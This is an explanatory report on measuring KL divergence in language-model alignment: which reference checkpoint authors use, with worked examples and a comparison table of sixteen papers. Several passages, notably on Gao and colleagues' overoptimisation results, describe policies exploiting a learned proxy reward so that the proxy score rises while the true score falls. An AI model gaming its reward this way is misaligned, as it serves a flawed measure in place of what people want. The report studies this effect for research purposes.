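# Which baseline should KL be measured against when reporting alignment results?

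## What KL from a reference model measures

A language model trained only on web text continues whatever text it receives. It does not reliably answer questions, and it has no particular tendency to answer them as its users would prefer. Developers therefore train it further, and the part of this training that targets human preferences is called alignment. Most alignment methods raise a numerical score, the reward, while keeping the model close to an earlier version of itself. Researchers usually measure how close the two versions are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory that compares two probability distributions. They plot reward against KL for each method and consider a method better if it reaches a higher reward at the same KL.

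A KL figure compares the model under test with an earlier model, and the figure depends on which one the researcher picks as the earlier model.

### From pretrained model to finished model

In reinforcement learning (RL), where a program learns by trial and reward, a language model is called a policy, written π. Given a prompt x (the text a user submits), it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. A reward model r is a second network that assigns a single score to a prompt and response together. Developers fit it to human judgements about which of two responses is better, so it can at best approximate those judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call this learned score the proxy reward and the score they treat as the truth the gold reward.

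The standard pipeline took shape in OpenAI's work on summarization. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, began with pretrained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, which had learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They trained these models on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, a step called supervised fine-tuning, which produced the SFT model. They then fitted a reward model to human comparisons of summaries and used RL to train the policy to get higher scores from the reward model.

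Pipelines have since grown longer. Lambert (2026) describes several in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, runs SFT on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs of responses, then RL on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. The preference stage commonly uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, went through SFT, RL, more SFT on some 800,000 samples, and more RL. Several 2026 recipes train specialist models separately and distil them into one; Kimi K3 had nine specialists. "The earlier model" can now mean any of half a dozen checkpoints, which are states of the model saved during training.

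### The definition, worked by hand

The KL divergence of a policy π from a reference model π_ref is the expected log-ratio of their probabilities, over responses drawn from π:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ]

The published figure is the KL averaged over many prompts, which researchers estimate in practice from samples. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural.

Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, a careful summary and a sloppy one. The SFT model writes the careful one with probability 0.2. After RL, the policy writes it with probability 0.5. The log-ratio is log(0.5/0.2) = 0.916 for the careful summary and log(0.5/0.8) = −0.470 for the sloppy one. The policy produces each summary half the time, so the KL is 0.5 × 0.916 − 0.5 × 0.470 = 0.223 nats.

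Real figures are usually larger, because real responses are long and the log-ratios add up token by token. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, about 24 tokens at a time. They aimed for a KL of 10 nats on the cheerful task and 6 on the descriptive one. At 10 nats, the policy gives its own responses, in geometric mean, about 22,000 times the probability that the reference does.

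Lambert points out in *Regularization* that this number is only loosely called a distance. Swapping the two models in the example changes the result to 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) = 0.193 nats, so a report also has to state the direction.

KL also violates the triangle inequality, which is the more serious problem when choosing a baseline. With an ordinary distance, the direct route is never longer than a detour. Suppose the pretrained model writes the careful summary with probability 0.05. The SFT model is then 0.140 nats from the pretrained model, and the final policy is 0.223 nats from the SFT model, for a total of 0.363. But the final policy is 0.830 nats from the pretrained model, more than twice that total. A reader therefore cannot convert a KL from the SFT model into a KL from the pretrained model by adding the SFT model's own KL from the pretrained model.

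### What the penalty does to the policy

In its most common form, alignment by RL looks for the policy that maximises

E_{y∼π}[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The KL penalty weight, β, is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL from the reference model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without this penalty, the policy that maximises reward puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, or on a few if they tie. This collapse would happen even with a flawless reward model.

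With the penalty, the problem has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective leaves β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π\*) for a given prompt. The first term does not depend on π, and the KL in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective.

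So the optimal policy is the reference with its probabilities tilted towards high reward. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. With the same reward and β, a different reference gives a different optimal policy, and a response that has zero probability under the reference stays at zero however high its reward.

In the example, let the careful summary earn a reward of 1 and the sloppy one 0, with the SFT model as the reference. Expected reward is then just the probability of the careful summary, and the formula gives these optimal policies:

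| β | Expected reward | KL from the SFT model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.27 |

Sweeping β in this way traces the reward–KL frontier, the highest expected reward reachable at each KL from a given baseline. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is because penalizing KL at β per nat and capping KL at a fixed value are two forms of one problem, with β as the Lagrange multiplier of the cap. β is therefore the slope of the frontier, the extra reward per additional nat of KL at that point. The frontier bounds every method, including those that never use a penalty, such as best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

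Trained models fall short of the bound. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal curve for a known reward and found their policies well below it after two million training samples, though longer training closed most of the gap. Researchers comparing methods are usually comparing such imperfect curves. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), for instance, compares a new method with an established one by varying the penalty weight for both, starting from SFT versions of a one-billion-parameter model.

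### KL as a budget

Two runs with the same β can end at different KLs. Ziegler and colleagues saw quite different values from different random seeds, which made the models hard to compare, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a target KL. A researcher who fixes the KL and measures how much reward was gained is treating KL as a budget. Lambert uses the phrase "KL budget" for distance from the initial model, and Gao and colleagues view KL as "a resource to be spent". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) plots the KL budget against win rate for DPO-type methods.

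Why should a nat cost anything? One reason is the fear of lost capabilities. A model that moves far from its starting point may forget things it could do before, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe KL as a proxy for how much of the base model's general ability survives alignment. (Their "base" model has already been through SFT.)

The other reason for the penalty is that the policy can exploit the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to keep the policy's summaries close to those the reward model had seen in training, since its scores mean little elsewhere. Gao and colleagues measured the effect synthetically, using a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels. As the policy moved away from the SFT model, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

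The right KL budget depends on the data used to train the proxy reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, cap KL at an explicit budget K and derive a bound for a simplified model. If the reward model is trained on M human comparisons, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Past about log M, more KL brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

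These two reasons may call for different baselines. Capabilities can come from pretraining or from a later stage. The range in which a reward model can be trusted depends on which model's responses the annotators compared, and that may be a third model.

### Three models that share the name "reference"

Stiennon and colleagues hardly had to choose which model to treat as the reference, because they used their SFT model for several purposes. It supplied the first summaries for annotators to compare, initialized both the reward model and the policy, and served as the reference for the KL penalty and the baseline in evaluation. Longer pipelines split these roles among several models, and authors still call more than one of them the "reference."

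The training reference is the model used in the KL penalty, π_ref in the formulas above. It is most often the instruction-tuned model, according to Lambert, but it can be an earlier RL checkpoint.

The recent policy, π_old, is different from the reference model. It is the snapshot of the policy from which proximal policy optimisation (PPO) collects samples. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced this RL algorithm for simulated robots and video games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO makes several updates on each batch of samples and limits how far those updates can move the policy from π_old. It usually does this by clipping the objective, which removes the incentive to push the ratio π/π_old outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. It can instead use a KL penalty against π_old, whose weight Schulman and colleagues also call β. On one simulated robot, the first round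 of updates moved the policy by about 0.02 nats. Although each step is small, the policy can still end up far from where it started after thousands of steps.

The reporting baseline, finally, is the model from which an author measures the published KL. It appears nowhere in the training formulas.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) uses both a training reference and a recent policy. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), clips the ratio of the current policy to the recent policy, π_old, and separately subtracts β · KL(π‖π_ref), where the training reference, π_ref, is usually the initial SFT model. In the iterative version, the algorithm copies the current policy into π_old at every step and into π_ref only at the start of each outer round. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports replacing the training reference periodically, which this report calls a reference reset.

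Some papers don't separate the reference model from the snapshot that generated the samples. *ShorterBetter* (2025) writes the clipping ratio relative to a "reference policy". *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) measures the KL penalty in its GRPO comparison runs from the snapshot that generated the samples, which is sensible because these models train from scratch and have no separate reference model. KL from such a snapshot helps keep training stable, but it doesn't measure total drift.

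The reporting baseline differs most clearly from the training reference when β is zero. Gao and colleagues switched the penalty off in all their RL experiments except those on the penalty itself, but still reported KL from the initial SFT model. They note that PPO's limit on each update indirectly slows the growth of that KL. Training without a penalty has since become common. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the recent recipes for AI agents that drop the penalty towards a reference and instead limit drift from the sampling policy. Readers cannot infer the reporting baseline from the training reference in such a recipe, because it has none. The two can also differ when there is a penalty. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) moves the penalty to the previous iteration's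 policy after each round, but its tables give KL from the first.

The name a paper gives its baseline is little help in working out what training that model has had. Aouad and colleagues call Gao and colleagues' starting point the "pre-trained policy", although Gao and colleagues had already trained every initial policy with two epochs of SFT. In Aouad and colleagues' own experiments, the "reference policy" is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model well past pretraining.

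Suppose the two-response summariser is trained with a modern pipeline. The pretrained model writes the careful summary with probability 0.05, and the SFT model with probability 0.20. DPO raises this to 0.35. RL starts from the DPO model, keeps it as the training reference, and ends at 0.50; the last PPO snapshot was at 0.49. The final policy's expected reward is 0.50 regardless of the reference model, but its KL is 0.0002 nats from the snapshot, 0.047 from the training reference, 0.223 from the SFT model and 0.830 from the pretrained model. An author plotting this policy against a rival has to choose one of these four numbers for the horizontal axis.

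## What alignment papers report

Authors who report KL usually measure it from the model at the start of their own training run, and they seldom justify the choice. Since 2019 that model has been a pretrained model, an SFT model or a model from an earlier round of preference training, but the names used for it have not changed to reflect these differences.

The table further down compares sixteen works published between 2019 and 2026, nine of them in the last two years. They were selected from searches for alignment papers that define or report a KL from a reference model, to cover a variety of work, including early reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), decoding methods such as best-of-n, DPO-type training, training in rounds, and reasoning models. The selection excludes papers that never discuss KL, and the counts apply only to these sixteen works.

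### From GPT-2 to the SFT model

Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep their policy close to "the pretrained model". For summarisation, this was GPT-2 as it came out of pretraining. For the style tasks, it was GPT-2 trained further on BookCorpus, a collection of books, though they still called it the pretrained model. They measured KL from the model after dividing its logits, the scores it turns into token probabilities, by a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, which makes likely tokens more likely. The reward also depended on the reference, because they scaled the reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference's responses.

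A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used a reference from one stage later in training. They penalised KL from their SFT model, "this original supervised model", and compared policies trained with different penalty weights. Labellers preferred the lightly optimised policies to the SFT model, but their preference fell with further optimisation, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. One policy in that comparison is labelled "KL 250". The task asked for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, so 250 nats comes to more than 5 nats per token.

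*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) measures KL from a 52-billion-parameter context-distilled model, the starting point for all its RL runs. Context distillation trains a model to answer without a prompt as it would with a long prompt of exemplary dialogues. The baseline is therefore neither a plain pretrained model nor an SFT model in the usual sense.

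The penalty had little effect in those runs. Its weight was 0.001 and the KL typically stayed below 100, so it typically subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. By the paper's conversion, a gap of 0.1 points means that people prefer the higher-scoring response 52.5% of the time. Bai and colleagues suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. They still measured KL, and found that reward rose roughly linearly with its square root.

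Bai and colleagues' explanation for the straight line between reward and √KL depends on the baseline. When a policy moves a small step away from a reference, KL grows with the square of the step, while reward normally grows in proportion to the step, so reward grows in proportion to √KL. This holds only if the reference is not already at a peak of the reward, and Bai and colleagues note that they had never optimised their initial policy for it. A checkpoint that has already been through preference training on a similar reward may be close to such a peak, so the straight line may not appear when KL is measured from that checkpoint.

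By 2023 and 2024 the SFT model had become the standard baseline. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which replaces human raters with an AI model, includes an optional penalty for moving away from "the original SFT policy". *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) starts the policy from the SFT model and penalises distance from an "initial anchor policy". *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) defines the reference as the SFT policy that "usually initializes policy training". By then many developers were training in several rounds, so a round often started from a model other than the SFT policy.

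### Training in rounds

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) went through five successive RLHF versions. Up to the fourth, Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model produces several responses to each prompt and is trained on the one the reward model scores highest. After that, Meta ran PPO starting from the rejection-sampling checkpoint. KL measured from that checkpoint would therefore leave out everything the earlier steps had changed.

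A team training in rounds can keep its first model as the reference or move the reference forward. *Safe RLHF* (2023) moves it, using an SFT model, Alpaca-7B, in the first round and the RLHF model from that round in the second. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) also sets the reference to the starting model of each round. Bai and colleagues instead returned to the context-distilled model and trained a fresh policy from it when new human comparisons came in. In its rejection-sampling runs, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) draws new responses from the current model in each iteration, because that needs fewer samples, but keeps the "starting checkpoint" of the whole run as the reference.

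The two-response summariser shows how much the choice of baseline can change the reported KL. After one round at β = 1, the optimal policy writes the careful summary with probability 0.40, and its KL from the SFT model is 0.11 nats. If a second round uses the same reward and keeps the SFT model as the reference, the optimal policy doesn't change. If the first-round policy becomes the reference instead, the optimal probability rises to 0.65. The reported KL for this new policy would be 0.12 nats if measured from the first-round policy and 0.47 nats if measured from the SFT model.

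Each round with a moved reference multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β). If the reward is unchanged and optimisation is perfect, k rounds at weight β produce the same policy as one round at weight β/k. A paper that moves its reference therefore has to state the number of rounds as well as β, or readers cannot tell how strongly the penalty constrained the policy.

### Decoding methods and DPO

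Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, so its natural reference is the model that supplies the samples. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) steer a frozen model as it generates text, using a separate network that scores partial responses. They plot reward or win rate against KL from their main model, Google's small PaLM 2-XXS, for their own method, best-of-n, PPO and DPO-type training. They keep to KL values below 10 because policies with higher KL show clear signs of overfitting.

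For the KL values on those plots, Mudgal and colleagues use the standard definition for trained policies and an upper bound, log n − (n − 1)/n, for best-of-n. Under this bound, a best-of-50 policy is at most 2.93 nats from its reference. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same bound, with the SFT model as reference, and extends the analysis to a softened version of best-of-n that sometimes picks a response other than the top one.

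One of Mudgal and colleagues' experiments has two stages. They apply their decoding method to a model that has already been through DPO, and give the total KL as about 5: 2.5 between the DPO model and the base model, and 2.5 from the decoding. But KL values do not add up, as the two-response example showed. The exact relation is

KL(π‖π_base) = KL(π‖π_DPO) + E_{y∼π}[ log π_DPO(y|x) − log π_base(y|x) ]

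The last term averages over the final policy's responses, so it equals the DPO model's own KL only if the average over the DPO model's responses is the same. Decoding selects high-reward responses, which DPO has probably already made more likely, so the sum may well be too low. The bound used for the decoding part overestimates that part's KL, and the published figures do not show which error is larger. In the plot, this combined method narrowly outperforms single-stage ones at larger KL.

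*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, which studies DPO-type methods, reports KL values and describes the reference as "usually" the SFT model. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, which presents an RL method, measures KL from the SFT policy at the end of training, on held-out prompts. It uses existing SFT models from a public model hub and lists as a limitation that their quality was hard to check. Comparing results with its KL values requires those exact checkpoints, since another SFT version of the same pretrained model would be a different baseline.

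A baseline can also be part of a theorem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) considers all policies within τ nats of a fixed reference, and its performance guarantee depends on how well the reference covers those policies' responses. Changing the reference changes which policies are within that distance. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), the fixed reference is "the base AI", and the theory does not specify what training it has had.

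### Reasoning models

The RL that produces reasoning models often starts directly from a pretrained model and changes it a great deal. *DAPO* (2025), an open system for this kind of training, starts from the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B and drops the KL term. The paper argues that RLHF aims to adjust behaviour without moving far from the initial model, whereas a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can be expected to move far from it. The reward is also harder to exploit, because a rule gives +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. This weakens one of the two reasons for measuring KL, but the model may still lose abilities it already had, and without a KL figure readers cannot tell how far it moved from the pretrained model.

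Other recent work keeps both a training reference and a recent policy, as *DeepSeekMath* does. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026), which covers reasoning and preference training, calls the recent policy the "previous policy". *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), on lower-resource languages, keeps both in memory along with the policy and the reward model. Its sampling model is three steps behind the policy, and its penalty measures distance from the policy's "original state".

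*Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) compares RL methods for preference training by their KL from a "frozen reference model". Over 400 iterations, KL rises from about 0.25 to 0.74 for GRPO, which is run without a penalty for moving away from the reference. It levels off near 0.43 for PPO and near 0.36 for the paper's new method. The paper calls GRPO's rise a textbook signature of over-optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the signature was a falling gold reward. A growing KL alone shows only that the policy is moving away from the reference.

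### The sixteen works side by side

The entries below are based on the passages where each paper defines its KL term or reports KL results. A dash marks a detail not given in those passages. "Sequence" means the KL covers the whole response.

| Work | Name for the reference, and the model behind it | Fixed? | KL value or penalty weight | Sequence or token | How computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
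| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | "Pretrained": GPT-2, tuned on books for the style tasks | Yes | Both: KL targets of 6, 8 and 10; weights of 0.03 and 0.1 | Sequence | Log-ratios on policy samples |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | "Original supervised model": SFT model | Yes | KL values | Sequence | Log-ratios on policy samples |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | "Initial policy", "base LM": context-distilled model | Yes | KL values, typically below 100 | Sequence | Policy samples during training |
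| *Safe RLHF*, 2023 | "Reference model": SFT model, then last round's policy | No | Weight | Penalty at each token | – |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2023 | "Original SFT policy": SFT model | Yes | Weight | Sequence | – |
| Mudgal and colleagues, 2024 | "Pretrained", "base", "initial": PaLM 2-XXS | Yes | KL values below 10 | Sequence | Log-ratios; upper bounds for best-of-n |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024 | "Reference": usually the SFT model | Yes | KL values, from seven weights | Sequence | – |
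| *Equilibrate RLHF*, 2025 | "Reference policy": starting model of each round | No | Weight | Sequence | – |
| *DAPO*, 2025 | "Initial model": pretrained Qwen2.5-32B | Penalty dropped | Neither | – | – |
| *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, 2025 | "Base-policy": SFT model | Yes | KL values | Sequence | Held-out prompts |
| Aminian and colleagues, 2025 | "Reference policy": SFT model | Yes | Upper bound | Sequence | Formula in n |
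| *f-GRPO and Beyond*, 2026 | "Reference model": – | – | Weight | Sequence | – |
| *Beyond Importance Sampling*, 2026 | "Frozen reference", "base model": – | Yes | KL values, 0.25 to 0.74 | – | – |
| *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, 2026 | "Base AI": left general | Yes | Weight | Sequence | Theory only |
| *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, 2026 | "Reference policy": left general | Yes | KL limit τ | Sequence | Policy samples |
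| Monteiro Paes and colleagues, 2026 | "Base model": SFT model | Yes | KL values, up to 9.14 | Sequence | Published estimator for best-of-n |

Eight of the sixteen works report KL values for actual policies. In seven of these, the baseline is the model from which training or sampling began; the eighth, *Beyond Importance Sampling*, says only that its reference is frozen. Twelve works hold the reference fixed, and two replace it every round. Six use an SFT model as the reference throughout, so KL measured against it excludes the changes made by SFT.

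Thirteen papers define KL over the whole response, but a reported number can still be ambiguous. The notation in *Beyond Importance Sampling* could mean either a total for the response or an average per token. If its value of 0.36 is a total, the policy has barely moved compared with the range plotted by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, whose KL axes run to 7.96 and 9.14. If it is an average, a 100-token response would have a total KL of 36 nats.

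Large developers do publish KL values in research papers, and the table includes examples from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. None of the sixteen papers is a developer's report on a released model, so the table doesn't show whether the model reports of 2025 and 2026 give any KL values. Recipes that drop the penalty towards a reference, as GLM-5 and Kimi K3 do, don't need to compute this KL during training, so their developers would have to measure it separately.

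### "Base", "initial" and "reference"

Seven of the works use "base" for the model they start or measure from. In *DAPO* and in Mudgal and colleagues' paper, it means a pretrained model. Bai and colleagues apply it to their context-distilled model and to the dataset they collected with that model. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* and in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' paper, it means a model that has already been through SFT. *Beyond Importance Sampling* and the theory of greedy alignment use the word without specifying a training stage. A reader who moves between the reasoning and preference literatures can therefore mistake the model one paper ends with for the model another starts from.

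"Initial policy" is also ambiguous, because authors differ on which model they treat as the starting point. It means the SFT model in Stiennon and colleagues' paper and the pretrained model in Mudgal and colleagues'. "Original policy" also has more than one meaning. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* uses it for the SFT model, but the survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) uses it for the snapshot from the previous update when explaining PPO's clipping. A few lines later, the survey uses "base model" when describing the KL penalty.

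In summarisation, "reference" can also mean a summary written by a human. Stiennon and colleagues report how often people prefer a policy's output to these "reference summaries". One chart can therefore show the preference rate against human summaries on its vertical axis and KL from the reference model on its horizontal axis.

Giving a checkpoint's exact name avoids this ambiguity. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' hyperparameter tables identify the safety model as Zephyr-7B-SFT-full, which is more specific than the main text's "base".

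### What a penalty weight leaves out

Five of the works specify only a penalty weight in their KL passages. The weight is not a reliable substitute for the distance, in part because papers use the symbol β differently. In the usual formula, β multiplies the KL. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* also multiplies the reward by 1 − β, so the KL's effective weight relative to the reward is β/(1 − β). Aminian and colleagues divide the KL by β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty. With β set to 0.5 in the two-response example, the optimal policy's expected reward is 0.65 under the usual formula, 0.40 under the *RLAIF vs. RLHF* formula and 0.29 under Aminian and colleagues' formula.

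Even with the same KL formula, the same penalty weight β can lead to different distances from the reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that the one-billion-parameter model ended at much higher KL than larger models trained with the same settings. It also reports that IPO, a method related to DPO but with a different loss, generally stayed closer to the reference than DPO at the same β.

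*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) compares a raw reward score with a transformed one that flattens out once a response is good enough, so the policy gains little by pushing further. At equal KL penalty weights, the flattened reward would have produced policies closer to the reference, and the comparison would have mixed the effect of the reward's shape with the effect of distance from the reference. The experimenters therefore looked for weights that would bring both kinds of run to the same final KL, using a rule of thumb to predict where each would settle. The flattened reward needed smaller weights. For the raw harmlessness reward they used six weights from 0.169 to 0.32, at intervals that look arbitrary because the weights were chosen to match KL.

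## The case for the checkpoint where the compared runs began

Comparing two runs at the same final KL only makes sense if both KLs are measured from the same model. The conventional choice is the last checkpoint the runs have in common, which in most preference-training papers is the SFT model. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, for example, the new method and PPO share one SFT model as both starting point and training reference. The two do about equally well on reward minus KL penalty, but a language model judge consistently prefers the new method's responses, and a difference in starting point can't explain that preference.

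### The frontier belongs to one reference

The reward–KL frontier depends on both the reference and the reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that there is exactly one optimal policy for a given reference, reward and KL cap. It also shows that a policy within the cap whose expected reward is ε below the best possible is at most ε/β nats from the optimal policy, where β is the slope of the frontier at that cap. So two methods that both come close to the frontier at the same KL have produced nearly the same model. If a method falls well below the frontier, some of its KL comes from changes that don't raise the reward.

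*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) includes the reference in its metric for the same reason. It measures how well alignment methods serve users who disagree with each other by comparing each method with the best policy within a fixed KL of a given reference. Most of these methods use a KL penalty in practice, but the paper replaces it with a cap so that every method is limited to the same set of policies.

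KL values measured from different references are not comparable. In the two-response example, the RL run that started from the DPO model ended with an expected reward of 0.50, only 0.047 nats from its start. The highest expected reward reachable from the SFT model at that KL is about 0.33, so if the run were plotted against the SFT model's frontier, it would appear to exceed the mathematical maximum.

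Monteiro Paes and colleagues turn the frontier into something a researcher can calculate. By the formula for the optimal policy, the log-ratio of π\* to π_ref is r/β − log Z. Averaging this over the optimal policy's responses gives KL(π\*‖π_ref). Averaging its negative over the reference's responses gives KL(π_ref‖π\*). When the two are added, log Z cancels, which leaves

E_{π\*}[r] − E_{π_ref}[r] = β · [ KL(π\*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π\*) ]

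The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. (Monteiro Paes and colleagues write λ for β.) In the two-response example with β = 0.72, the two KLs are 0.223 and 0.193 nats, which sum to 0.416. Multiplying this sum by β gives 0.30, which equals the rise in expected reward from 0.20 to 0.50.

This formula requires the optimal policy, which nobody has before training. But the gain also equals the covariance between the reward and the weight exp(r/β)/Z over the reference's responses. A researcher can estimate it by sampling the starting model many times, scoring the responses, weighting each by exp(r/β), and subtracting the plain average reward from the weighted average. In the example, careful summaries get four times the weight of sloppy ones, so they make up a fifth of the samples but half of the total weight. The estimated gain is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. The same samples also give the KL, which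 is the weighted average reward divided by β, minus log Z, or 0.50/0.72 − 0.47 = 0.22 nats.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the frontier in this way for two tasks. They used a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and the seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model to respond safely to prompts designed to elicit harm. They drew 10,000 responses per prompt, although about 1,000 were usually enough. Best-of-n, with n from 1 to 10,000, stayed on or near the frontier at every KL. PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short of it at every KL tested, even though the plots show each method's best run from an extensive hyperparameter search.

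The experiments measured the learned reward and did not test whether people would agree with it. Part of DPO's gap may come from its different target, since it never uses the reward model. Best-of-n also needs many samples, almost 10,000 per prompt at the high-KL end of the curve.

Still, an absolute limit is more informative than a ranking. If PPO beats GRPO by a little, it matters whether each is near the best possible reward for its KL or far below it. Anyone with the starting checkpoint and the reward model can estimate that limit before training anything. In principle the same calculation works from the pretrained model, but the estimates converge slowly at large KL, where the pretrained model's samples rarely include the responses that the optimal policy favours. A finished policy is usually much further from the pretrained model than from the SFT model, so most of the useful part of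 the reward-KL curve would be at large KL.

### Regular curves from a fixed start

Gao and colleagues provided the classic evidence that reward follows a regular curve when KL is measured from a fixed initial policy. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, each on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. In most experiments, the policy was an SFT version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters. They shifted the reward scores so that the initial policy's average score was zero.

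They found that two short formulas described the gold reward R, written in terms of d = √KL:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

RL: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The fitted constant a sets how fast gold reward rises at the start, and the fitted constant b sets how fast exploitation of the proxy reduces it. The derivative is zero at the peak, which is at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for RL. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so gold reward peaked at a larger d and reached a higher value. For RL, a single value of a worked for all proxy sizes.

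Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The RL formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the start.

Two other results support the same conclusion. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, trained against the same proxy, reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL, although the larger policy started with a higher reward and gained less. Each KL was measured from that policy's own SFT model, so the pattern holds across equivalent starting points as well as for a single checkpoint. Runs with different penalty weights also fell on the same curve of gold reward against KL, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.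 They claim clean trends only within each method, because RL and best-of-n use KL at very different rates.

Both formulas give zero gain at d = 0, which is correct only if d is measured from the model where training or sampling began. If KL were measured from the pretrained model instead, the same run would start at a positive KL, and neither formula would fit without extra constants.

Both formulas also use the square root of KL, as Bai and colleagues' straight line did. So does Aouad and colleagues' bound. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of the reference can gain more than σ√(2K). That is 1.4σ at 1 nat and 2.8σ at 4 nats, so quadrupling K doubles the bound. The proof assumes a "reward-blind" reference, one whose choice of response carries no information about the reward. An SFT model meets this assumption only roughly, because demonstrations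 reflect what people like, and a checkpoint already trained with DPO on similar preferences doesn't meet it at all.

In 2026, Monteiro Paes and colleagues revised the 2022 result by showing that the frontier follows the square root of KL exactly when rewards are Gaussian, and the Jeffreys divergence in general. In the two-response example, the square-root formula predicts a gain of 0.27 at 0.223 nats, but the true maximum is 0.30.

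The other revision concerns the peak in gold reward. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no simple law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues tested whether the highest gold reward grows as √(log M), as their bound predicts, where M is the number of comparisons. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and used a 70-billion-parameter gold model as the annotator. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99% of the variation in the highest gold reward, against 57% for linear growth. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed reference instead of training policies, so the law still needs testing with RL. If it holds, a peak at 8 nats means little unless the paper also reports how many comparisons were used to train the reward model.

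### Where the reward model can be trusted

If the SFT model wrote the responses that annotators compared, KL from the SFT model also helps predict when the reward model's scores will become unreliable.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains why even unlimited comparisons between the SFT model's responses wouldn't remove the problem. A reward model of limited capacity cannot match human preferences everywhere, so training finds the best fit on those responses, which is generally not the best fit on the responses the policy writes later.

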